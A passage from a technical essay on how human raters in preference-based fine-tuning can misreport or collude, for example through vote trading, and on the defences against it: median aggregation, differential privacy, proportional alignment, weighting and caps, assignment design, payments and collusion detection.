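$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \kappa_i=\max_\pi\sqrt{z_\pi^\top\,\Sigma_i^{-1}z_\pi}.$$

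The matrix $\Sigma_i$ records how much the features differed between the responses that rater $i$ compared. The coefficient $\kappa_i$ is large if some policy relies on a combination of features that hardly varied in those comparisons. The coefficient covers every possible policy, not just the best one, because a lie could lead to any of them. The rater can't influence $\kappa_i$ by labelling differently, but the developer can lower it by choosing more varied pairs. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater roughly halves the bound.

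The bound's numerical value is less useful, because $C$ is large. Suppose there are ten features between −1 and 1, a rater whose weights are all 0.5, and pairs whose differences in each feature are independent and have an average square of 1. With 10,000 comparisons, the part of the formula after $C$ is about 0.1, ignoring the logarithm. But $C$ includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible score, and for scores up to 5 that factor is about 150. The resulting bound is 15, while the best and worst policies for this rater differ by only 10, so the bound rules nothing out, although the actual gain may be much smaller.

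Kleine Buening and colleagues also find that the remaining incentive to misreport is mostly harmless. A rater whose best strategy does not depend on the others' reports never reverses the sign of a weight. Such a rater may exaggerate a weak preference to make an estimation error less likely to reverse it, but this does not worsen the paper's bound on lost welfare.

Exaggeration matters more if the developer adds the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the policy then depends on the size of each median, not just its sign. If three raters value detail at 1, 3 and −2, the median is 1. The rater who values it at 1 can label as if the value were 3, which raises the median to 3 and gives that rater more detail.

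### What the median does to welfare

Without the box assumption, strategyproofness can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues derived a worst-case limit from elections, under which a strategyproof method with $k$ raters loses $(k-1)/k$ of the best possible average welfare, or 90% with ten raters. In their construction, each rater has a different favourite response worth 1, and everyone values the same compromise at almost 1 and all other responses at almost nothing. Choosing the compromise would give an average welfare of nearly 1, but when there are many possible compromises, the lotteries that Gibbard's theorem allows rarely select the right one. Following a single rater gives an average of about $1/k$.

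Each response in this construction has a feature of its own, so a policy that gives one response more often must give the others less often. The box assumption rules this out. With it, and with honest raters, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss in average welfare by

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}\;+\;C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\kappa^*$ measures how well a rater's comparisons cover the best policy, taken for the rater whose comparisons cover it least well. The second term comes from estimating each rater separately. It grows with $k$, so a pool ten times as large needs a hundred times as many comparisons from each rater to keep it the same.

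The first term is the welfare lost by using the median of the raters' weights instead of the mean, which would maximise welfare. This loss disappears as the pool grows only if the median and mean are equal in the wider population. The term implies that it always disappears, and the proof assumes that the median and mean converge whenever extreme weights are rare, which is wrong for lopsided opinions. Suppose 60% of raters value a feature at 1 and 40% value it at −2. The median is 1 and the mean is −0.2. The policy maximises the feature and gives an average welfare of −0.2, whereas minimising it would give 0.2, so the loss stays at 0.4 however many raters take part.

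The developer should therefore compare the median and mean weight on each feature before relying on the welfare bound.

### Two raters who support each other's feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues bound a rater's gain from misreporting when everyone else's data stays fixed, so the bound covers one rater at a time. The following new example, which is not one of their results, satisfies all their assumptions and gives the developer exact estimates. Each of three features can have any average from −1 to 1, and three raters value the features as follows.

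- Rater 1: (3, −1, −1)
- Rater 2: (−1, 3, −1)
- Rater 3: (−1, −1, 3)

Each feature has one strong supporter and two mild opponents, so all three medians are −1 and the policy minimises every feature. Each rater loses 3 on their favourite and gains 1 on each of the others, for a net loss of 1.

| Reports | Features in the policy | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | (−1, −1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
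| Raters 1 and 2 support each other's feature | (1, 1, −1) | 3 | 3 | −5 | 1 |
| Rater 1 cheats, rater 2 keeps the pact | (1, −1, −1) | 5 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| All three report (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If raters 1 and 2 support each other's feature, both medians become positive. Each member of the pact gains 4, and rater 3 loses 4. Both forms of group-strategyproofness fail because every member is strictly better off.

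More data would not help. The bound on a lone rater's gain shrinks as each rater labels more comparisons, but each member of the pact gains 4 however many comparisons the developer collects. Pessimism doesn't help either, because the confidence sets allow for random errors in the labels, and the two raters report their false preferences without random error.

The pact is also easy to carry out. As in the linear model of pooled training, both raters can label every pair as if they were a single honest person with their combined weights, here (2, 2, −2).

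As in other vote trades, each member has a reason to cheat. If rater 1 cheats while rater 2 keeps the promise, rater 1's welfare rises from 3 to 5 and rater 2's falls to −3.

If all three raters agree to label as if their weights were (1, 1, 1), each feature has one more vote than it needs, so a single defector can't change the result. But if raters 1 and 2 both withdraw their support from rater 3's feature, each raises their own welfare from 1 to 3, and rater 3's falls to −5.

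In this example, honest reports lead to the policy with the lowest total welfare, and the three-way lie leads to the one with the highest. Averaging the honest weights would also have given the highest total, because the average weight on every feature is positive. But averaging lets a single rater gain by lying. Rater 1 could report (3, −3, −3), which makes the average weights on the other two features negative and raises rater 1's welfare from 1 to 5. The median blocks that lie, but only by ignoring how strongly each rater cares, which is why the raters can gain by trading.

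In a larger pool, a pact needs enough members to reverse a majority. If 300 raters divide equally into the three types, each feature has 100 supporters and 200 opponents. The pact then needs 51 raters of the first type to support the second feature and 51 of the second type to support the first. The other 98 raters of those two types gain just as much as the members without labelling anything falsely. With exact estimates and no penalty for drift, a pact with 49 members on each side changes nothing. A pact needs far fewer members where the pool is almost evenly split on a feature, and a developer can find such features by counting how many raters have a positive estimated weight on each one.

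## Capping what a group can gain

The Pessimistic Median of MLEs limits only what a lone rater can gain by lying. A developer who can't eliminate a coalition's gain can still try to limit it. Two methods have proofs that cover groups. One adds noise to training, and the other ties each response's probability to the share of raters who might rank it first. Simpler measures, such as counting every rater equally or dropping unusual raters, have weaker guarantees and can hurt honest minorities as much as coalitions.

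### What rater-level privacy guarantees

Differential privacy began as a way to publish results from personal data without revealing any one person's data. It applies to procedures that involve chance, so that the same labels can lead to different finished systems. A training procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private at the level of the rater if

$$\Pr[M(D')\in O]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in O]$$

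for every set $O$ of possible systems and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one rater's labels. The rater may change one label or all of them.

People gain little by lying when their reports barely affect the outcome. McSherry and Talwar used this idea to design auctions in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007). They showed that when a procedure is differentially private, honesty is approximately the best choice whatever people want, and that this protection against lying extends to coalitions.

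To derive the bound, let $u$ be a rater's utility from the finished system, with the worst possible system at zero. Expected utility is then the integral of $\Pr[u>s]$ over all $s\ge 0$. One rater's lie raises each of these probabilities by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, so it raises the integral by no more than that. For a coalition of $t$ raters, switch the members from honest to false labels one at a time. Each switch changes one rater's data and multiplies expected utility by at most $e^\varepsilon$, which gives

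$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(M(D_t))\big]\;\le\;e^{t\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\big[u(M(D_0))\big],$$

where $D_0$ contains the honest labels and $D_t$ the coalition's false ones. The same argument applies to the distance between a rater's utility and the best they could have, which can shrink by no more than the same factor. The last column of the table uses both limits.

| Coalition size, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | Largest factor | Most a member can get if honesty gives half the possible range |
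|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 50.5% |
| 10 | 1.105 | 54.8% |
| 50 | 1.65 | 69.7% |
| 100 | 2.72 | 81.6% |
| 300 | 20.1 | 97.5% |

A group of ten raters can therefore gain at most about 10.5%, but the limit would allow a group of 100 to gain most of what it could want. The proof doesn't depend on the members' aims or how they divide the lying, so it covers burying, vote trading and favours between friends.

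The guarantee must become weak for large enough groups, because a system that no group could change could not learn from its raters. In a pool of 40 with $\varepsilon=0.01$, even if every rater reversed every label, the probability of any given result would rise by at most 49%. Such a system learns almost nothing from the pool. The bound is useful for coalitions of up to roughly $1/\varepsilon$ raters, and the pool must be much larger than that for training to work.

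The limit also applies to the trained policy. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, add noise only when they fit the reward model. Anything the developer computes from the private reward model is equally private, as long as the computation doesn't use the labels again. If the reward model is private at the level of the rater, the limit therefore holds for the policy at any $\beta$, unlike the earlier limit based on a coalition's share of the labels.

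### Why privacy for single labels is not enough

Cho and Sun protect one record at a time, meaning a prompt, its two responses and the label, because users may reveal something like a diagnosis in a prompt. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) protects single labels. Neither guarantee limits a rater's influence to $e^\varepsilon$ if the rater supplies many labels.

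A rater with $m$ labels can change the data in $m$ places, so by the chain argument the factor becomes $e^{m\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ per label and 250 labels per rater, the factor is about 12 for one rater and 148 for two. A developer who reads "$\varepsilon=0.01$" in a privacy report needs to check whether it applies to a label or a person.

The obvious repair is to divide a rater's privacy allowance equally among their $m$ labels. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows why this works badly with randomised response, which protects labels by flipping some at random. With 50 labels per rater and a total allowance of $\varepsilon=3$ for each rater, the developer must flip 48.5% of the labels, which leaves very little signal. The error also grows with the number of labels per rater, although more data ought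 to reduce it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore add noise to the training steps instead of the labels. At each step, they average the gradients from each rater's labels, where a gradient is the direction in which a label moves the model's weights. They discard raters whose averages lie far from most others, average the rest and add random noise. In theory, this reduces the error by a factor of about $m\sqrt n/\sqrt d$ for $n$ raters with $m$ labels each and $d$ features, ignoring constants. With 1,800 raters and 50 labels each, the error should be smaller than with noisy labels unless the model has more than about 4.5 million features.

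### What the noise costs

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, using 50 labels from each of 1,800 raters. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those the model wrote before preference training. At $\varepsilon=3$, a two-billion-parameter model won 39% of these comparisons, so preference training had made it worse. At $\varepsilon=8$, it won 63%.

Neither setting gives a useful limit on manipulation. The factor for one rater is about 20 at $\varepsilon=3$ and 2,981 at $\varepsilon=8$. The method also allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability $\delta$, set at 0.00001 for one rater. This allowance grows with each rater added to the coalition. At $\varepsilon=3$ it exceeds 1 for a coalition of five, so the formal guarantee then rules out no amount of manipulation.

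Moving from $\varepsilon=8$ to 0.01 makes the requirement 800 times stricter. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the part of the error that comes from noise depends on the number of raters times $\varepsilon$, so the developer would need 800 times as many raters, about 1.4 million, to keep that part the same. This extrapolates an error bound far beyond the experiment, but it suggests that a pool of a few thousand raters is too small for limits like those in the table.

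Spreading the same number of labels across more raters reduces the effective noise. At $\varepsilon=3$, it fell from 0.461 to 0.139 when each rater supplied 5 labels instead of 50.

### Collectives under private training

The group bound describes the worst case, and private training may hinder coalitions well past the point where the bound stops being useful. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026) tested this on classifiers in *Crowding Out the Noise*, using the framework of algorithmic collective action. As in the earlier experiments, the collective planted a special character in résumés and changed their labels to a chosen target. It also altered a patch or grid of pixels in two sets of images and shifted one feature in data on bank customers, again changing the labels to a chosen target.

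The researchers trained with differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which caps the length of each example's gradient and then adds noise. They tried six values of $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 15, each with collectives of different sizes and three random seeds. For each value, they looked for the smallest collective that could make the classifier give the target label almost every time the signal appeared. On all four datasets, stronger privacy required a larger collective.

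This result does not follow from the group bound. The guarantee covers single examples, so at $\varepsilon=1$ the bound for a collective with 100 examples is a factor of $e^{100}$, which is too large to be a useful limit. The noise and the shortened gradients still hindered the collectives.

Solanki and colleagues also prove a theorem about a collective that can choose its data afresh at every step to steer the model towards target weights. After $T$ steps, the remaining distance from the target is, with high probability, at most

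$$(1-\eta B)^T\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|\;+\;\frac{\sigma C}{b}\,\Gamma_T\,\Delta.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\theta^*$ the target, $\eta$ the step size, $\sigma$ the noise level, $C$ the maximum gradient length and $b$ the smallest batch. $B$ grows with the collective's share of the data, so a larger collective closes the gap between the starting model and the target faster. The second term comes from the noise. $\Gamma_T$ accumulates the noise over the steps, and $\Delta$ scales it with the number of weights. More noise weakens this guarantee of the collective's success, but a weaker guarantee doesn't prove that the collective fails, so the evidence for a protective effect comes from the experiments.

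Privacy reduced the classifiers' accuracy by very different amounts.

| Dataset | No privacy | $\varepsilon=15$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank customers | 82% | 82% | 80% |

Solanki and colleagues conclude that firms can't use privacy to keep out collectives without making their own models uncompetitive. The photograph data support this, and the other data support it less well. On the résumé data, a firm that had accepted the initial loss of ten points could tighten $\varepsilon$ from 15 to 1 without losing any more accuracy.

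None of these models was trained on preferences, and the researchers leave open how well collectives do when they act through preference data. Raters usually can't plant a signal in the responses, they each supply many labels, and they care more about a policy's probabilities than about a single predicted class. But the gradient limit would affect a reward model. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B, and training limits each label's gradient to 0.5. Dissenting labels have the largest gradients, so the limit weakens the 40 dissenters and doesn't affect the majority. The fit then gives A a 67% chance of winning instead of 60%, so honest dissenters lose influence even if nobody has coordinated.

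Noise could strengthen or weaken the pacts themselves. Solanki and colleagues suggest that people may join a collective more readily if they believe privacy hides their part in it. But with strict rater-level privacy, members of a pact couldn't tell from the finished model whether a partner had kept the promise.

### Giving each group its share

Population-proportional alignment, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, limits groups without adding noise. It treats all raters who share a favourite response as one player. Pooled comparisons don't reveal how large each group is, but they do set an upper limit. Everyone who ranks response $y_i$ first prefers it to every alternative, so their share $w_i$ can't exceed the response's lowest head-to-head support,

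$$u_i=\min_{y\ne y_i}P(y_i\succ y).$$

The policy gives each response a probability proportional to this limit, $\pi(y_i)=u_i/\sum_j u_j$.

In the earlier example, 52 raters rank A, B, C and 48 rank B, A, C. A's lowest support is 52%, B's is 48% and C's is zero, so the policy gives A 52% of the time and B 48%. Burying A has no effect, even if all 48 of B's supporters do it, because A's support against C never falls below 52% and C still has no support against B.

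In other cases, a group can gain by lowering its rivals' limits. Suppose 40 raters rank A first and are evenly split between B and C for second place, 30 rank B, C, A and 30 rank C, B, A. The limits for A, B and C are 40%, 50% and 50%, and A's probability is 28.6%. If all 40 report the ranking A, B, C, the limit for C drops to 30% while B's rises only to 60%, and A's probability increases to 30.8%.

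Kim and colleagues prove that a group's misreporting can never raise its favourite's probability above

$$\frac{u_k}{u_k+1-w_k}\;\le\;\frac{1+w_k}{2}.$$

The group can't increase $u_k$ by lying, because it already ranks its favourite first. It also can't push a rival's limit below the share of raters who rank that rival first, and those shares add up to $1-w_k$. In the example, the tighter limit is 40% and the looser one is 70%. The looser limit is still 50.5% for a group with 1% of the raters. A developer who doesn't know $w_k$ can use $u_k$ as a limit, since $w_k\le u_k$ makes the denominator at least 1.

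These figures limit the favourite's final probability, part of which it would have had with honest labels. They also don't account for changes in the other options' probabilities. In the example, the 20 supporters of A who prefer C to B raise A's probability by two percentage points, but C's falls from 35.7% to 23.1% and B's rises by more than ten points. These supporters benefit only if their preference for C over B is slight.

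Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't strictly strategyproof and describe the bound as a weaker form of that property. The bound's narrow definition of a group matters more in practice. When a prompt has only two responses, the rule gives each a probability equal to its share of the labels, which is the average that pooled training produces in the linear model. The two raters who traded votes across two queries would therefore gain exactly as much as before.

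Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films to measure how much a group could raise its favourite's probability by misreporting. The average gain was 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under a version of their rule that slightly favours responses with higher limits. They also fine-tuned a language model, but in that experiment they measured proportionality and win rates, not manipulation.

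By design, the rule gives some probability to less popular responses. In the film test, the original version's choices beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's. Sharpening the rule raises the 60% figure but weakens the protection for small groups. No method can guarantee each group a positive fraction of its share and also always select a Condorcet winner.

### Equal weights, caps and trimming

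Counting each rater equally stops a coalition from gaining power by labeling a lot. In the earlier pool of 40, four raters supplied 1,500 labels each and the other 36 shared 4,000. Any two of those four supplied 30% of the labels but would have only 5% of the weight if each rater counted equally. However, if twenty of the other 36 agreed to lie, equal counting would raise their share from 22% to 50%. It would also reduce the influence of the raters who label most, who may be the nurses or lawyers the developer hired for their knowledge.

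Giving each rater equal total weight can even help a coalition if the developer does it across the whole dataset. Suppose nine raters each label ten comparisons about tenancy law. Seven of them also label 240 comparisons on other subjects, and the other two label nothing else. Those two supply 22% of the tenancy labels. Under equal weighting, each of their labels counts 25 times as much as a label from the other seven, and their share of the weight on tenancy law rises to 88%. A developer can avoid this by equalising weights within each topic.

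A cap on labels per rater is less drastic. With a maximum of 250 in the same pool of 40, the two busiest raters would supply 10% of the labels, but the developer would lose half the data. A separate cap for each topic also stops a few people from supplying nearly all the labels on a subject that hardly anyone else covers. It works badly where only a few raters are qualified. If only two people in the pool read Welsh and their labels are capped, other people's labels will largely determine how the model scores answers in Welsh.

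Trimming removes raters whose labels look unlike everyone else's. Zhang and colleagues' training method does this to reduce the noise it needs. It always drops a rater whose average gradient is close to those of fewer than half the raters in the batch, and always keeps one whose average gradient is close to those of at least two-thirds. It also stops training if the batch is too divided. When the raters form two tight groups that are far apart, training continues only if the smaller group makes up less than about 11% of the batch (ignoring the noise in the test), and the method then drops that whole group.

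Trimming distant raters is reasonable if all raters share one reward function, as Zhang and colleagues assume, because a distant rater is then a statistical accident. If raters disagree in what they value, trimming excludes consistent minorities. The threshold for "close" also tightens as raters supply more labels, so a minority that labels more is more likely to be dropped. In the college-admissions example, the few students who need to read about Pell Grants would agree with one another and differ from everyone else, just as a coalition might.

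A coalition is harder to detect if it rarely misreports. If its members falsely mark down a response to one prompt and label 49 other prompts honestly, their averages barely change. Trimming works best at removing small groups that misreport on nearly every prompt, but it is just as effective at removing small honest groups that disagree with other raters on nearly every prompt.

| Method | Guarantee | Group size at which it is informative | Main cost |
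|---|---|---|---|
| Rater-level privacy, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $t$ raters raise a non-negative expected utility by a factor of at most $e^{0.01t}$ | Up to a few dozen raters | Heavy noise, unless the pool is enormous |
| Rater-level privacy, $\varepsilon=8$ | The factor is at most $e^{8t}$ | None; it is 2,981 for one rater | Moderate noise |
| Privacy for single labels | $k$ changed labels raise it by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ | Groups with fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$ labels between them | Noise that grows quickly if the guarantee must cover whole raters |
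| Population-proportional alignment | A group can't lift its favourite above $u_k/(u_k+1-w_k)$ | Any size, if the members share a favourite and don't trade across prompts; loose when others also like the favourite | More answers that most raters like less |
| Equal weight per rater | $t$ of $n$ raters hold $t/n$ of the weight | Small shares of the pool, if influence is proportional to weight | Less influence for experts; distorted weights on narrow topics |
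| Cap of $c$ labels per rater | $t$ raters supply at most $tc$ labels | Small shares of the labels on each topic, under the same condition | Lost data, especially where few raters are qualified |
| Trimming | No limit on the gain | No guaranteed size; it mainly removes small groups whose labels differ throughout | Loss of honest minorities who agree with one another |

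## Organising collection so that coordination does not pay

Noise, caps and trimming act on labels raters have already given. A developer can also make a pact harder to form or keep through its choice of who labels which comparisons, what raters can see of one another's work, where it recruits them and what it pays them.

### Random assignment

If raters pick their own comparisons, a few of them can supply every label on a narrow topic. Random assignment takes that choice away. Suppose 5 of 100 raters form a coalition, and the developer collects three labels on each comparison and keeps the majority. Two members can decide the result of any comparison they choose if raters select their own work, but if the developer draws the three raters at random, the coalition has a majority on only about 0.6% of comparisons.

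Under pooled training, random assignment spreads the coalition's influence without reducing it, because the five raters still supply about 5% of the labels on every topic. Two raters can also still trade votes, because their agreement doesn't have to name particular comparisons. For example, a promise to "mark medical answers the way I would" applies to any medical comparison the rater is assigned.

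Agreements that rely on item numbers are easier to break. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016), which designs payments for crowd workers, describes workers who agree to give one answer to odd-numbered tasks and the opposite answer to even-numbered ones. The organiser can prevent this by assigning tasks at random and shuffling the numbers. But raters read the prompts, so they can agree to answer according to topic instead.

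Random assignment is harder to use when questions require expertise, as in tenancy law. The developer must either send questions to people who can't judge them or draw from the few raters who can, and in such a small group even two colluding raters would supply a large share of the labels.

When feedback comes from a product's own users, who write their own prompts, the developer can't assign prompts to raters. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that this also rules out two common quality checks, questions with known answers and repeated questions. User feedback still needs some protection, because ordinary upvotes and downvotes can change a model for all its users, as Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis*.

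### Keeping acquaintances apart

A developer who knows that certain raters are friends can avoid giving them the same comparisons. The friends then can't copy each other's labels or outvote a third rater together. They can still trade votes, because pooled training uses one friend's false label on a medical answer even if the other never sees that answer.

The developer may have to guess which raters know each other. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, describes a method that uses workers' past work on the same tasks to estimate how likely they are to collude, then recommends new teams of people who are unlikely to do so.

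Separating raters makes it harder to compare them. If two raters have judged none of the same comparisons, their answers can't be tested for copying. Partial overlap is a compromise, and the assignment scheme in *Sequential Peer Prediction* achieves it by giving every task to at least two workers but never giving two workers exactly the same set.

### Labels that members can't prove to one another

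Each member of a vote trade gains by breaking the deal, so partners who don't trust each other need proof that the other kept it. Raters can give that proof if they can open a page of their past labels and show it to a partner. The developer can prevent this, much as a secret ballot does, by hiding past labels and letting raters change a label without trace until the batch closes. A screenshot taken before then doesn't prove what the final label was.

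Publishing the data can undo this secrecy. Suppose the developer releases the labels grouped by rater, with names removed. Before the release, a rater tells a partner how they labelled 20 comparisons. Twenty labels can form about a million patterns, so probably only one row matches, and the partner can read the rater's other labels from it. Publishing only the totals for each comparison would prevent this, but outside researchers would lose the data they need to study how raters disagree. Secrecy also prevents raters from pointing to their own record in a dispute over the quality of their work.

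These measures do not stop raters who work side by side and watch each other's screens, or friends who would keep a promise to misreport even if nobody could check.

### Separate recruitment pools

Recruitment partly determines whether raters who want to coordinate end up in the same project. Suppose 20 friends who are willing to coordinate are registered with an agency that has 1,000 workers. If the developer draws 100 workers at random, the chance that at least two of the friends are selected is about 61%. If the agency has 10,000 workers, the chance is under 2%.

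Drawing a fifth of the raters from each of five unconnected agencies also limits any group from one agency to a fifth of the pool. This may especially hinder vote trading, because traders have to want opposite answers, and people who do are more likely to come from different communities. They can still meet on an online forum.

The developer then has five workforces to train and supervise. The workforces may differ in language, pay or outlook, and those differences can look like coordination within an agency. For rare skills, there may be only one pool of raters.

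### Charging participants for their effect on others

Economists often encourage honesty by charging each participant for the loss their report causes everyone else. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, that share one fine-tuned model and its cost. Each group reports a reward model and how many members it has. The provider then trains the shared model to maximise the total reported value, minus a penalty for drift from the original model.

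If groups are not charged, a group that places some value on every response, but not the same value on all of them, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite, which makes the policy give that response less often. Sun and colleagues prove that a version of the standard charge, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, makes honesty each group's best choice whatever the others report.

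The guarantee covers only one participant at a time, and two acting together can get around it. Suppose three raters choose between a formal and a casual style, with no penalty for drift. Raters 1 and 2 would each pay \$10 for the casual style, and rater 3 would pay \$50 for the formal one. Each rater is charged the value the other two would have had without that rater, minus the value those two get when that rater takes part.

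| Reports from raters 1 and 2 | Style | Rater 1 pays | Rater 2 pays | Rater 1's net benefit | Rater 2's net benefit | Rater 3's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Formal | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 | \$30 |
| Rater 1 claims \$60 | Casual | \$40 | \$0 | −\$30 | \$10 | \$0 |
| Both claim \$60 | Casual | \$0 | \$0 | \$10 | \$10 | \$0 |

Rater 1 loses \$30 by exaggerating alone. If Rater 1 and a second rater both exaggerate, the casual style would win even if either one's report were removed, so neither pays. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied this vulnerability to coordination in 1979.

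This pact is more stable than a vote trade. As long as rater 2 claims \$60, rater 1 gets the casual style and pays nothing whether or not rater 1 also lies, so rater 1 gains nothing by breaking the pact. Rater 2 does take a risk, because rater 2 would owe \$40 if rater 1 reported honestly.

The charge deters a group that the provider knows about, but not two people who register separately and hide their connection. If raters 1 and 2 had registered as one participant, they would have had to pay \$50 for a result worth \$20 to them.

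Charges suit customers who buy a shared model better than paid raters. A developer could give each rater a bonus and deduct charges from it, but raters would have to put a dollar value on differences between responses, and those with more money could afford to claim higher values.

### Paying raters to agree

A developer might instead pay raters when their labels match a colleague's, but two raters can collect that money without reading anything by always marking the response on the left. Researchers in peer prediction, which studies how to reward honest answers that nobody can check, have designed payments that limit this. One counts matches on comparisons that two raters share and subtracts matches between their labels on unrelated comparisons, so raters who share some comparisons also need separate ones.

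Suppose the better response is on the left in half of the comparisons, and so is the longer response. An honest rater identifies the better response 80% of the time.

| What both raters do | Matches on shared comparisons | Matches on unrelated comparisons | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always mark the left response | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always mark the longer response | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

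The subtraction removes the profit from always marking the left response, but not from following a rule that depends on the responses themselves, which here pays almost three times as much as honesty. *Sequential Peer Prediction* analyses only workers who report the same label for every task, on the grounds that random assignment and shuffled numbers help exclude more complicated schemes. That reasoning applies to the odd-and-even pact but not to a rule about response length.

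This payment also rewards vote traders for keeping their pact. If both label by their combined preferences, they match on every comparison they share, so the developer pays them extra.

Honest raters whose preferences are in the minority score poorly. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer the shorter response, 30% always prefer the longer one, and the shorter response appears on the left in half of the comparisons. A majority rater averages 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and a minority rater averages 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is worse than flipping a coin. Minority raters could earn more by labelling like the majority, so the payment gives them a reason to lie even if they have not agreed to coordinate.

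Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) designed payments under which workers can't profit by colluding or by misreporting the quality of their work, and tested them in simulations (*A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification*). They assumed that workers want money, but a rater who cares how the finished model behaves may accept lower pay to change it.

*Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) says that earlier peer-prediction designs prevent collusion among fully rational workers, but argues that workers in repeated tasks can rarely find their best strategy exactly, which makes collusion more likely. Its own approach uses a signal of workers' true accuracy, which can come from tasks with known answers.

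Preference comparisons usually have no known answers, so *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking each rater against their own earlier answers and paying a bonus for consistency. The bonus is meant to discourage careless work, not collusion, and it favours raters who collude. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a truthful rater whose scores for two responses differ by 1 gives the same label on two showings of the pair only 61% of the time, while a colluding rater who follows a fixed plan does so every time.

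### Looking for pacts in the labels

A developer can look for raters who depart from the fitted model in the same way. The developer scores each label 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the model's predicted probability that the first response would be chosen. For each pair of raters, the developer correlates these differences over the comparisons that both labelled. If two raters differ from the model only by chance, the correlation should be close to zero.

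A hundred raters form 4,950 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of pairs would flag about 248 even if every rater were honest. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% requires a correlation cut-off of roughly 0.27 if each pair shares 250 comparisons, and 0.74 if it shares 25. Raters who agreed to lie on one comparison in 50 would rarely reach either cut-off.

Raters who share an opinion also differ from the pooled model in correlated ways. For example, two raters who like short answers more than most will differ from it in the same direction on many prompts. The developer can allow for this by estimating how much weight each rater gives to qualities such as length, then correlating only the differences those weights don't explain.

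That correction can also hide a pact. The partners in the earlier vote trade labelled exactly as two honest raters with their combined preferences would, so no test of the labels alone can tell the two cases apart, however much data the developer has.

Copying among raters can be detected without ground-truth labels, although *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* describes collusion as impossible to detect without them. That description is right for a pact that imitates sincere preferences. KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014) detected copied opinions without such labels in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*. An e-commerce company gave them ratings of 20 items by 123 people, 36 of whom had admitted to colluding, in about six groups of 2 to 11 people. The colluders wanted to be paid without doing the work. The researchers reported that one member of a group rated the products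 and the others copied the ratings with small changes.

The detector subtracts each item's average rating from the individual ratings and measures how similar the remaining deviations are for each pair of raters. It flags pairs whose cosine similarity, which is 1 for deviations in identical proportions, exceeds 0.85. On the company's data it found 94.7% of the colluders, and 85.7% of the people it flagged were colluders. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues suggest that some of the other people it flagged may have colluded without admitting it.

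These rates imply that the detector flagged about 7% of the people who had not admitted anything. That matters more when collusion is rare. If 10 of 1,000 raters colluded and the error rates stayed the same, the developer would flag nine or ten colluders and about 70 innocent people. Collusion was unusually common in the company's data because the sample leaned towards surveys where it was known to have occurred.

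KhudaBukhsh and colleagues concede that people with very similar preferences may look like colluders, but argue that sincere agreement becomes unlikely across many unrelated products. This argument is weaker for language-model responses, because a taste for short or cautious answers can affect ratings on every prompt. They also expect raters who want to change a result, unlike copiers, to give ordinary ratings to most products and extreme ones to a few targets, so their detector may miss these raters.

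*Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) estimates the probability that each pair of workers colludes on a task. Its model assumes that colluders always give the same label and that other workers err independently around a correct answer. The model is also biased towards finding that most pairs don't collude.

They tested it on simulated groups of ten workers, three or five of whom colluded on half or all of the tasks. With three honest but colluding workers, the model identified the right pairs more often as the number of tasks grew. When the three guessed at random instead, and the model wrongly assumed that everyone was equally accurate, its success fell at 1,000 tasks. A standard method that ignores collusion did worse, wrongly classifying the colluders as experts because they agreed so often. Preference questions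 may have no correct answer, so a model like this can wrongly flag two people who share an opinion as a colluding pair.

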